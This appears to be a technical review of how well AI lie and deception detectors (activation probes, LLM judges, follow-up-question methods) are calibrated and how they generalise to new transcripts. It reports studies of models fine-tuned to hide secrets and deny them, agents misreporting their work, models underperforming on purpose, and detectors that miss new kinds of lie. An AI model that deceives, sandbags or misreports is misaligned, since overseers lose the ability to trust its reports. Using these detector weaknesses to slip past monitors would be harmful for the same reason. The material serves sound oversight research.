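
Logistic regression is trained to minimise log loss. Once every training transcript is on the correct side of 0.5, doubling all the weights lowers the loss on every one of them. A lie with a weighted sum of 2 has a probability of 0.88, which rises to 0.98 when the weights are doubled and to 0.9997 when they are doubled again. Larger weights would always lower the loss further, so no set of weights is best, and training pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues,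 2021) describes the result as nearly a step function.

New transcripts won't all fall on the correct side of the detector's boundary. An honest one with a weighted sum of 1 gets a 0.73 probability of lying from the original weights, 0.88 after one doubling of the weights and constant, and 0.98 after two. Multiplying the weights and constant by the same positive number never changes the order of the transcripts, so AUC stays the same even as the error grows.

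Accuracy may not reveal wrong probabilities either. Tripling the log-odds of the ten transcripts' scores moves lie A from 0.9 to 0.999, honest transcript C from 0.7 to 0.93 and lie F from 0.3 to 0.07. AUC is still 0.875 because the order of the scores is unchanged, and accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is still 80% because no score crosses it. However, the Brier score worsens from 0.144 to 0.182 and log loss from 0.436 to 0.580.

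More training data reduces overconfidence slowly. Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression with no penalty on its weights is overconfident even when examples far outnumber inputs and the data follow exactly the kind of formula it fits. With plenty of data, the overconfidence is roughly proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. Pacchiardi and colleagues had 48 inputs and 1,792 training transcripts. A probe with 8,192 inputs would need about 306,000 transcripts for the same ratio. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed inputs, which activations are not, so this is only a rough guide. Training on every token instead of every transcript makes the dataset look much larger, but tokens from the same reply are not independent evidence.

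Regularisation deals with the cause. The usual form, called L2 or weight decay, adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

loss = mean log loss + (λ/2) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

Each doubling of the weights quadruples the penalty but lowers the log loss by less than the doubling before it. For the lie with a weighted sum of 2, the first doubling lowers the log loss by 0.109 and the second by only 0.018. At some point, a further increase would add more to the penalty than it takes off the log loss, so the weights stay finite.

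The penalty strength λ has to be chosen, and setting it too high also harms calibration. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) works out how calibration depends on λ for simulated data. In one noisy example, the classes in the training data were perfectly separable whenever there were fewer than about 2.4 examples per input. In that range, when an almost unpenalised classifier gave cases a 75% probability of being positive, only about half of them were. Increasing λ reduced this overconfidence and eventually produced underconfidence.

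Researchers usually choose the regularization strength λ that gives the fewest errors on held-out data. Clarté and colleagues found that choosing the λ with the lowest held-out log loss made the classifier significantly less overconfident in most of their settings, with almost the same error rate. The exceptions were settings with a lot of data and a lot of noise. Choosing by log loss takes no extra work, so it seems a sensible default for probes whose outputs people will read as probabilities.

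Guo and colleagues also found that accuracy and the quality of the probabilities can move in opposite directions in image networks. Late in training, one network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss got worse. Calibration also kept improving as they increased weight decay past the point that gave the best accuracy.

If the probe is already trained, temperature scaling is a natural fix. A temperature of 3 divides the log-odds by 3, which exactly undoes the tripling. The temperature must be fitted on labelled transcripts that the probe wasn't trained on. A probe that separates its training transcripts perfectly would appear underconfident on them, so fitting on those transcripts would push the temperature towards 0.

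### Subject models with different score levels

A detector can rank each subject model's transcripts perfectly and still fail on a mixture of them. Suppose it gives these scores to four transcripts from each of two subject models, X and Y:

| Subject model | Honest | Lies | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 1 |
| Y | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.75 |

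Every score for Y is 0.4 higher than the matching score for X. In the pooled set, each of Y's two lies scores higher than all four honest transcripts, but each of X's two lies scores higher than only X's two honest transcripts. The lie therefore has the higher score in 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 of the 16 pairs of a lie and an honest transcript, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

With any single threshold, the detector classifies at most 6 of the 8 transcripts correctly. At 0.25 it catches all four lies but also flags both of Y's honest transcripts. At 0.65 it flags no honest transcripts but misses both of X's lies. At 0.45 it flags everything from Y and nothing from X, so it classifies only 4 of the 8 correctly.

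Recalibrating on the pooled transcripts can hide the fault. With isotonic regression, scores of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0, scores from 0.3 through 0.6 become 0.5, and scores of 0.7 and 0.8 become 1. Half of the transcripts now at 0.5 are lies, so the detector is perfectly calibrated on the pooled set. But among those transcripts, all of X's are lies and all of Y's are honest, so an auditor investigating only X would be badly misled.

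Mapping each subject model's scores separately fixes this. Subtracting 0.4 from Y's scores would give a pooled AUC of 1, and a threshold of 0.25 would then classify all eight transcripts correctly. In Platt scaling, correcting this kind of offset requires a different b for each model.

Estimating an offset takes labelled transcripts from each subject model. Shifting the scores until every model has the same mean takes no labels, but it assumes that the models all lie equally often. This would work for X and Y because both lied half of the time. But if Y had no offset and had lied in all four transcripts, its scores might look the same, and matching the means would make the detector miss two of the lies. An auditor who wants to know which of several models lies most can't make that assumption.

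Something close to this happens in practice. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) compares five ways of measuring how confident four such oracles are, with 6,000 samples for each combination. One of these measures behaved almost identically on two of the oracles by the usual standards:

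| Oracle | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 0.812 | 0.425 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 0.813 | 0.088 |

The calibration error was almost five times as high on one oracle as on the other, although accuracy and AUC were nearly the same. Someone who had checked the probabilities only on Gemma-3-27B would have had no reason to expect the larger error on the other oracle. These scores predict whether an oracle's answer is right, not whether a model has lied, but applying a deception score to a different subject model raises the same problem.

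### Scores that were never probabilities

Some detectors output scores that aren't designed to be probabilities, even if they fall between 0 and 1, such as an average over tokens. Suppose a probe gives 0.95 to each token of a false claim and 0.05 to every other token. In a reply of 100 tokens, 10 of which make the false claim, the average is 0.14. In a reply of 20 tokens with the same 10-token claim, it is 0.5. An honest reply averages 0.05. The averages rank the replies perfectly, but neither 0.14 nor 0.5 is the probability that the reply contains a lie.

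Platt scaling or isotonic regression can turn a probe's average token scores into reasonable probabilities if the replies are of similar length. If the lengths vary, a map from the average alone can't be right for all of them, because an average of 0.14 might come from a long reply containing one lie that the probe scores highly or from an honest reply whose tokens all score slightly high. The map would need the length as a second input, or the probe would need a better way to combine its token scores.

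Taking the highest token score instead of the average causes the opposite problem. If each token of an honest reply had an independent 1% chance of a high score, 63% of 100-token honest replies would contain at least one high score.

A judge's grade from 0 to 10 also has to be converted to a probability. The simplest method is to collect labelled transcripts and count how many at each grade are lies. If 20 of the 50 transcripts with a grade of 8 are lies, then a grade of 8 means a 0.4 probability of a lie on similar transcripts. This conversion loses no information, because the grade only ranked the transcripts.

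Asking the judge for a probability directly doesn't solve the problem, because judge models tend to be overconfident, a tendency that *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines in 14 models. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asking each oracle to state its confidence as a number gave the lowest AUC and the highest ECE of all five methods on every oracle. Classifiers that aren't chatbots can also be overconfident. One hallucination detector in *HalluScan* checks whether one text logically supports another. It put 74% of its scores between 0.9 and 1, largely regardless of whether the response contained a hallucination.

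Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tried to get better probabilities from a judge's activations. Their judges compared two answers and chose the better one. A linear probe, trained to minimise the Brier score, then estimated the chance that the judge had chosen correctly. They compared this estimate with the confidence that the judge itself stated. The ranges below cover six judges, and a lower ECE is better:

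| Test questions | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions on correctness from the training benchmark | 0.074–0.213 | 0.018–0.075 |
| JudgeBench (new) | 0.107–0.263 | 0.048–0.135 |
| RewardBench (new) | 0.007–0.078 | 0.067–0.190 |

The probe did better than stated confidence for all six judges on the first two sets and worse for all six on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easier, so the judges were right more often. Their high stated confidence therefore happened to be justified, while the more cautious probe understated their chances of being right. A judge that always claimed 95% confidence would look well calibrated on any test where it was right 95% of the time. The good result for stated confidence on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that it would be well calibrated elsewhere, and the probe's poor result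 seems partly due to a change in the base rate, here the share of correct verdicts.

### When the score no longer tracks lying

Despite the faults described so far, the score still carries information about lying, at least within one subject model. A change in how the score relates to lying is more serious, because recalibration can't restore lost information.

A small example from one of Afrin and Shihab's proofs also applies to lie detection. A detector gives half of the transcripts a score of 0.25 and the other half a score of 0.75. On the old transcripts, 25% of the low-scoring group and 75% of the high-scoring group are lies, so the detector is perfectly calibrated and its AUC is 0.75. On the new transcripts, 75% of the low-scoring group and 25% of the high-scoring group are lies. The base rate and the mean prediction are both still 0.5, so comparing them doesn't reveal a problem, but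 every probability is off by 0.5 and the AUC is 0.25.

An increasing map can't put the two groups in the right order. At best, it gives every transcript 0.5, which makes the detector calibrated but unable to tell the groups apart. A decreasing map would work, but we would need labelled transcripts to know that one was needed.

The relation between a probe's scores and lying weakens more often than it reverses. If a probe mostly detects an instruction to lie, lies told without such an instruction will score much like honest replies. On deceptive transcripts from outside their training data, the five probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.72. Recalibrating a weak probe on labelled transcripts moves its probabilities towards the base rate. An auditor who sees that every transcript gets a probability near the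 base rate knows not to rely on the probe, but recalibration won't help to find the lies.

Finding lies that a detector ranks too low requires changing the detector. Pacchiardi and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.42 when a model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. Replacing its yes/no inputs with differences in log-probability raised the AUC to 0.74. A strictly increasing map of the old scores would have left the AUC at 0.42. The other option is to retrain the detector on the new kind of transcript. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting to the training data improved the probes.

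### Maps fitted on old transcripts

In practice, a developer is likely to fit a map on old transcripts and hope that it still works on new ones. Afrin and Shihab tested this directly with their judges. They used eight kinds of task, including mathematics, code and summaries, with 40 answers for each. For every pair of tasks, they fitted maps on 24 answers from the old task and tested them on 24 from the new one. They also fitted maps on 16 labelled answers from the new task, which they kept separate from the test answers. Eight judges gave 448 such transfers:

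| Map | Labels used for fitting | Mean change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24, old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 24, old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24, old task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | 16, new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16, new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Calibrating with 16 labels from the new task worked better than calibrating with 24 from the old one. Temperature scaling did better than Platt scaling in both cases, probably because it estimates only one number. With so few labels, that advantage can outweigh its inability to correct an offset.

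The judges' raw scores had a mean Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Temperature scaling on the old task lowered it to 0.267, and on the new task to 0.243, which is only slightly better than always predicting 0.5. The scaling therefore helped mostly by reducing the judges' overconfidence, not by turning their scores into informative probabilities. These judges were small models with a mean AUC of only 0.611, so their scores contained little information to recover.

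The pattern was different for stronger judges, whose Brier scores got worse with Platt scaling fitted on the old task. Four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a mean Brier score of 0.299. Old-task scaling worsened it by 0.018 on average, while scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, started at 0.232. Old-task scaling worsened its score by 0.052, and new-task scaling improved it by the same amount. This is only one judge, but the result suggests that scaling fitted on old data may do more harm when the original probabilities are better.

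Afrin and Shihab tested whether the difference between the shares of correct answers on the old and new tasks could predict when an old map will fail. The correlation between this difference and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Measuring the difference also requires labels from the new task, which are better used to fit a new map.

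Unlabelled transcripts can't guarantee a correct map from scores to probabilities, however many there are. Suppose every new transcript has a score of 0.6. The share of lies among them might be 25% or 75%, and the unlabelled data would look the same in both cases. Any method must therefore give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Corrections that don't use labels, like the one for a changed base rate, avoid this only by assuming something about how the new transcripts relate to the old ones.

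Even a good calibration map can change which transcripts a detector flags if the threshold isn't adjusted too. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on all the other tasks, the share of answers that passed a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell from 74% to 37%. A developer who has set a threshold on raw scores to give an FPR of 1% has to apply the same map to the threshold as to the scores. If the map is strictly increasing, the detector then flags exactly the same transcripts as before.

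## How have published detectors performed on new transcripts?

Published detectors often reach AUCs of 0.95 or more on transcripts that resemble their training data. On new kinds of lie, AUC tends to fall to between 0.6 and 0.75, and a threshold chosen on other data may catch hardly any. Few studies check whether a detector's probabilities are accurate.

### New topics and new sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built one of the earlier detectors that read a model's activations. Despite the paper's title, the detector is designed to detect false statements, whether or not they are lies. A small neural network takes a language model's activations as it reads a sentence, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and returns the probability that the sentence is true. Its scores therefore run in the opposite direction from a lie detector's,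 where a high score indicates a lie.

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, about half of them true. They trained a detector on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLaMA 2 7B, two models from Meta. Accuracy varied widely by topic. With LLaMA 2, it was 92% on cities but only 69% on chemical elements.

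The next test changed the form of the sentences too. OPT-6.7b wrote 245 statements of its own, and three people fact-checked them and judged 48.6% to be true. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector did poorly, classifying about 70% of the statements as true. Azaria and Mitchell therefore used 30% of the statements to choose a new threshold and tested it on the rest, about 170 statements:

| Layer of OPT-6.7b | AUC | Accuracy at 0.5 | New threshold (average) | Accuracy at new threshold |
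|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.76 | 61.9% | 0.87 | 70.5% |
| 28th | 0.76 | 63.6% | 0.88 | 71.3% |
| 24th | 0.74 | 61.3% | 0.88 | 69.9% |
| 20th | 0.72 | 60.3% | 0.91 | 65.9% |
| 16th (middle) | 0.66 | 55.7% | 0.81 | 65.0% |

Changing the threshold raised accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points at every layer, with the same detector. Judged only by its accuracy at 0.5, the detector seemed to barely work, but the AUCs already suggested that a better threshold existed. The best layer also changed, from the 20th on the six topics to the 28th on the model's own statements.

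The new thresholds are also indirect evidence about calibration. If the probabilities were calibrated, any statement with a probability above 0.5 would be more likely true than false, so 0.5 would be the most accurate threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.88 improves accuracy only if most of the statements between 0.5 and 0.88 are false. The detector's probabilities for these statements were therefore too high.

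Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt this detector for LLaMA 30B and tested it on simple negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" in place of "The earth orbits the sun". On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, its accuracy was 81% to 83% depending on the layer, but it fell to between 37% and 41% on the negated versions.

These results are worse than guessing, since about half of the negated facts were true. A badly placed threshold alone would not normally cause this, because a detector that ranks well but has a threshold far too high or too low puts nearly every sentence in one class and gets about 50% right. An accuracy of 37% suggests that the detector ranked many sentences backwards. A detector that ignored "not" altogether would get about 18% right, so this one may have partly ignored it.

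Levinstein and Herrmann then added more training data, including the original, unnegated versions of the test sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They conclude that the detector had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences, rather than truth itself.

The follow-up-question detector of Pacchiardi and colleagues, also from 2023, was less reliable on less familiar transcripts. Its AUC was close to 1 on unseen questions of the kind it was trained on, 0.76 on lies told to reach a goal, and 0.46 on one fine-tuned model. In some settings it would also have needed a new threshold, set with labelled data. In Azaria and Mitchell's test, about 74 labelled statements were enough for a gain of 6 to 9 points.

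### A threshold set on tokens instead of replies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the Apollo probe in a 2025 paper, training it on pairs of prompts that encouraged either honesty or deception. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original paper reported a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the probe, they could reproduce its reported performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code.

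The Apollo probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the threshold for a 1% FPR should be the 99th percentile of those averages on honest replies. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and took the 99th percentile of their individual scores. Correcting this lowered the TPR on a set of role-plays from 96% to 73.2%.

The fall in TPR after the threshold was corrected is surprising. Averaging smooths out extreme scores, so the 99th percentile of single tokens would usually be higher than that of whole replies. The old threshold would then have been too strict, and correcting it would have raised the TPR. Because the TPR fell, the old threshold must have been too low, so it probably flagged more than 1% of the honest replies.

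Differences in reply length can produce this result. Suppose 97 honest replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and three others have two tokens each, with average scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The short replies contribute only six of the 19,406 tokens, so far fewer than 1% of tokens score above 0.1, and the pooled method sets the threshold there. All three short replies have averages above 0.1, which makes the real FPR 3%. A threshold set on the averages would be 0.6, which only one reply in 100 exceeds. A lie averaging 0.3 would be caught at the pooled threshold but missed at the correct one. Cooney and colleagues don't say whether reply length was the cause in the real data.

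The mistake would not have shown up in the AUC. It affected only the claim about how many lies the probe catches at a given false positive rate, which matters most to someone who wants to use the probe.

The correction to the probe's results may not be final. Cooney and colleagues call the discrepancy "apparent", and the 73.2% is for one dataset. They also point out that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, greatly altered the TPR. They thank one of the original authors, Bilal Chughtai, for discussion and feedback, though this doesn't mean that he endorses the correction.

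### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on prompted lies and on lies from the 13 models they had trained to hide something. The prompted lies came from Varied Deception, a set of about 5,000 replies to trivia questions under 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. For the trained models, they mixed questions about the secret with similar questions that the model answers honestly. For example, the models that assume the user's gender were asked 78 questions about gender and 80 about other things, such as the user's age or hair colour, so a detector can't do well by flagging every personal question.

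The Apollo probe, the Did-You-Lie probe and a version of Pacchiardi and colleagues' detector were trained separately for each of the 13 models, so each was tested on the same model it was trained on. Their training data came from prompted answers about simple facts, such as which country a city is in, so the test transcripts contained a kind of lie that was not in the training data.

The table gives medians, except that the judge's result on prompted lies is the range over the two models Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned. They show the judge's AUCs only in a chart.

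| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Judge model | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |

The starting values are less certain than they look in the table, because the medians don't match the paper's separate results for the two original models well. Those results are 0.84 and 0.95 for Apollo, 0.88 and 0.93 for Did-You-Lie, and 0.76 and 0.80 for unrelated questions. The decline is large with either set of figures.

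The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes had the same AUC of 0.75, which hid a large difference in their balanced accuracy, 0.52 for Apollo and 0.65 for Did-You-Lie. Apollo flagged lies only 4 percentage points more often than honest replies, so its flags were almost useless. Did-You-Lie flagged lies 30 points more often than honest replies.

Apollo's AUC shows that its scores still contained some information about lying, but its threshold made little use of it. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.91 allows a balanced accuracy of at most 0.83, and an AUC of 0.75 allows at most 0.68, which would still be a poor result. By this rough estimate, worse ranking explains about 15 of the 33 points that Apollo lost, and the threshold explains the rest.

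This loss could have occurred even if the threshold hadn't drifted. Cooney and colleagues had aimed for a strict FPR of 1%. Under the same assumption about bell curves, a detector with an AUC of 0.75 catches only about 9% of lies at an FPR of exactly 1%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. So a result of 0.52 could mean that the threshold worked as intended and the ranking was too weak to catch many lies at such a low FPR, or that scores had shifted. The TPR and the FPR together would distinguish these explanations, but balanced accuracy alone can't.

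Cooney and colleagues also tested whether the training or the kind of lie caused the detectors' poor results on the trained models. They used a system prompt to tell an original model to assume the user's gender and deny knowing it. Apollo did no better than on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.68, and the unrelated-questions detector also failed. These two detectors apparently can't detect this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUC of at least 0.90, so its decline on the trained models seems to come from the fine-tuning.

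The judge's much higher score of 0.82 is partly a product of the experiment's design. The judge reads the subject model's written reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which that reasoning revealed the secret. The judge also depends on having this reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53, compared with 0.84 for Apollo, on prompted lies from Llama-3.3-70B, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering.

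Asking a model whether its own statements are truthful may work surprisingly well. Researchers at Anthropic tried this with several models and found an average AUC of 0.82, even though the models had been fine-tuned to tell some of the lies. However, the fine-tuning had not taught them to defend their lies consistently in other contexts, such as when asked to detect lies. A model that had learned to keep defending its lies would probably be harder to catch this way.

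### New kinds of lie

Two studies from 2026 measured how much AUC falls when the kind of lie changes. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, from eight families of models. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to detect lies in transcripts, using about 5,000 examples in each training run. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than prompting the same model without fine-tuning.

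Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further rounds of training did not close the gap in performance between familiar and new lies. Combining several datasets to vary the training lies didn't close it either.

Some detectors did work in new settings, but mostly when the lies resembled those they were trained on. A detector trained on models that denied being able to produce ASCII art (pictures made of text characters) also did well on models that deliberately played bad chess. In both cases the model claims to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on factual lies did not do well on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned surface features of each setting, such as agreeing with the user or denying an ability. Doubtful labels in some settings may also have contributed to the poor results.

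Goyal and colleagues found an even larger fall with probes on four open-weight models. With the most data and full access to the model's layers, the average AUC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training, which always followed an instruction to deceive, and 0.67 on new kinds. Of the new kinds, the probe on Llama-3.3-70B did best on a game in which the system prompt can also tell the model to lie, though its AUC was 0.18 lower than on the training lies. It did worst when the model gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question to avoid causing harm, with an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. The result for a Mistral model was 0.47.

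This pattern fits the suspicion that a probe partly detects the instruction to lie, and the effect of extra training data supports it. AUC on new kinds of lie held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined slightly, while AUC on familiar lies kept rising. The decline averaged 0.015 to 0.028 when the probe could read the model's hidden layers, and extra data helped in two cases. But an auditor who tested the probe only on familiar lies would have concluded that collecting more transcripts was worthwhile.

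Access to the model's hidden layers helped probes detect familiar lies but not some new ones. On familiar lies, a probe given one hidden layer and trained on 100 transcripts reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers. On the harmful multiple-choice questions, AUC was highest when the probe saw only the text and a summary of the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, and adding hidden layers lowered it slightly. Goyal and colleagues think the hidden layers may contain more details specific to one kind of lie, which the probe then learns to rely on.

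Their transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and deceptive replies from open-weight models. Cooney and colleagues describe its original results as discouraging too. Both Apollo-style probes and the unrelated-questions method had balanced accuracies near 0.5 in many of its settings. Goyal and colleagues note that detectors failed especially often when the lie couldn't be identified from the transcript's text alone.

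Like Hopkins and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues report AUC instead of accuracy, so their results don't show how many lies an auditor would catch. If the scores for lies and for honest statements follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.75 catches about 4% to 9% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. The share could be quite different if the scores are distributed another way.

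### False alarms on new conversations

A very high AUC doesn't guarantee a good TPR either. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on AI agents that use software tools and are under pressure to misreport their work. The probes read the activations of a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes a record of what a Gemini agent did, so they work more like a judge reading someone else's transcript than like a probe of the subject model's own beliefs.

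The probe for falsified claims had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive records at an FPR of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. If the scores of honest and deceptive records had followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with this AUC would have caught about 71% at an FPR of 1%, so the probe was far less useful at strict thresholds than its AUC suggests. The percentages match 21 and 7 out of 37 records, so the test may have been small, which would make the exact figures not very reliable.

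These FPRs also need careful interpretation, because they are calculated over single turns of an agent's work, while the TPRs are calculated over whole records. If an honest record has ten turns, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, and one flagged turn is enough to flag the record, about 18% of honest records would be flagged. An auditor who reviews whole records would need the FPR for whole records.

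A threshold set in advance on a tidy research dataset may not keep its false positive rate in everyday conversations. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this problem for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These detectors detect harmful requests rather than lies, but researchers set their thresholds in the same way.

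Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold so that a detector would flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then counted false alarms on harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of what real users typed. One of the detectors was a linear probe trained by logistic regression, the same basic type as many deception probes. Its results for four subject models were:

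| Subject model | Intended FPR | FPR on ToxicChat | FPR on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 5% | 19.8% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3 | 5% | 12.4% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 5% | 16.6% | 25.6% |
| Vicuna | 5% | 16.4% | 15.2% |

An auditor using this probe who had planned for 50 false alarms per 1,000 harmless prompts would have faced between 124 and 256. Other detectors had the same problem. On WildChat, the false positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of five detectors and four models.

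Chance explains only part of this. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that an FPR of up to about 9% would not be surprising, because a threshold set on 200 prompts is imprecise, but most of the results were higher. They also checked whether a few suspicious prompts in WildChat explained the high rates, but removing those with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

The probe's training data probably made the problem worse. Its harmless training examples included prompts from Dolly. The threshold was set on different Dolly prompts, but these still tended to score lower than real users' prompts, so the threshold was too low for real traffic. A deception detector could have the same problem if the honest transcripts used to set its threshold come from the same source as those used to train it.

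Setting the threshold on real users' prompts mostly kept the false positive rate (FPR) close to the intended rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on one part of ToxicChat and tested it on another, the linear probe's FPR was about 3% to 5% for an intended 5%, and 0.4% to 1.2% for an intended 1%. Thresholds also carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either of them, though not perfectly.

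Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds for their deception probes on Alpaca, a collection of instructions like Dolly, so the FPR on real conversations could be several times the intended 1%. We can't estimate the actual rate from the jailbreak results, because those concern different detectors and different scores.

### Calibration on new transcripts

There is very little published evidence on calibration. Among the studies in this section, only Levinstein and Herrmann's includes calibration curves for a truth or lie detector on new material, and these cover a single topic, scientific facts. The other studies mainly report AUCs, accuracies and TPRs rather than Brier scores or log losses. Outside this group, Agarwal and colleagues calculated a Brier score for the suspicions of Werewolf players rather than for a purpose-built detector.

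Even Levinstein and Herrmann report only accuracy for the negated sentences, where calibration was most in doubt, but that accuracy is low enough to show that the probabilities were wrong. If a detector is calibrated, more than half of the sentences with a probability above 0.5 are true, and more than half of those below 0.5 are false, so its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 can't be below 50% except by chance. The detector was right about four-fifths of the time on ordinary facts but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated ones, so its probabilities for the negated sentences were badly wrong.

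Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that makes calibration unlikely by design. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe without any labels. It uses pairs made of a sentence and its negation, and adjusts the probe to lower this loss, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two sentences are true:

loss = (1 − p₁ − p₂)² + (min(p₁, p₂))²

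The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a sentence and its negation. The second term is meant to stop the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, but it also favours confident answers whether or not they are correct. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe's probabilities towards 0 and 1 even when the language model's activations leave doubt about which sentence is true.

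In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probe mostly learned to recognise negation. At the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for ordinary sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each group was true. Its accuracy was 55%. If every sentence had received the average output of its group, the Brier score would have been about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 from a constant output of 0.5.

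A check of calibration-in-the-large would have missed these errors, because the average output across ordinary and negated sentences together was about 0.50, almost exactly the share of true sentences. The errors appear only when the two groups are considered separately.

Probes tend to be more accurate than asking the language model itself for the probability that a statement is true. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods and found that in many cases the probes' advantage came simply from better calibration when the model was uncertain. Some researchers had concluded from this advantage that models know the truth and say something else, but the model's own probability may just be less accurate, so a disagreement between a probe and a model's answer is not always a sign of a lie.

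## How much do wrong labels and small samples distort the results?

Accuracy, AUC and calibration all compare a detector's scores with labels for which transcripts are deceptive. Wrong labels can make a perfect detector look mediocre, or make one that has learned the labellers' mistakes look excellent. Small test sets add random error, especially when many transcripts share a question or scenario.

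### Why lies are hard to label

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a model knows its reply is false, so they usually assume it still believes the answer it gave in a neutral setting.

However, the prompt may have changed the model's belief. If a system prompt tells Google's Gemini that it is Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini is very hard to talk out of the claim. If the prompt only tells it to pretend to be Qwen, it drops the role once the user says it can stop. In the first case, Gemini may sincerely "believe" that it is Qwen, but comparing the claim with its usual answer would label it a lie.

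The model may also be playing a role. In one test prompt, the model guards secret documents at a facility that may have had a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that it is, but writes the reply like a scene from a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice. It seems to be writing fiction rather than trying to fool anyone, so whether the reply counts as a lie depends on how lying is defined.

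Finally, the model may give the false reply by reflex. Hopkins and colleagues repeat a comparison with stick insects, which mislead other animals without planning to. They suggest that a model with low confidence may similarly change its answer because of how a user frames the question. A model trained to do badly on a test unless it sees a password may also have learned only which answers to give. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

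Asking the model doesn't reliably show whether a label is right. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B 40 questions about each of four hidden traits that it had not been trained to have. It said it had each trait in response to 7 or 8 of the 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most one question per trait.

### How many labels are wrong?

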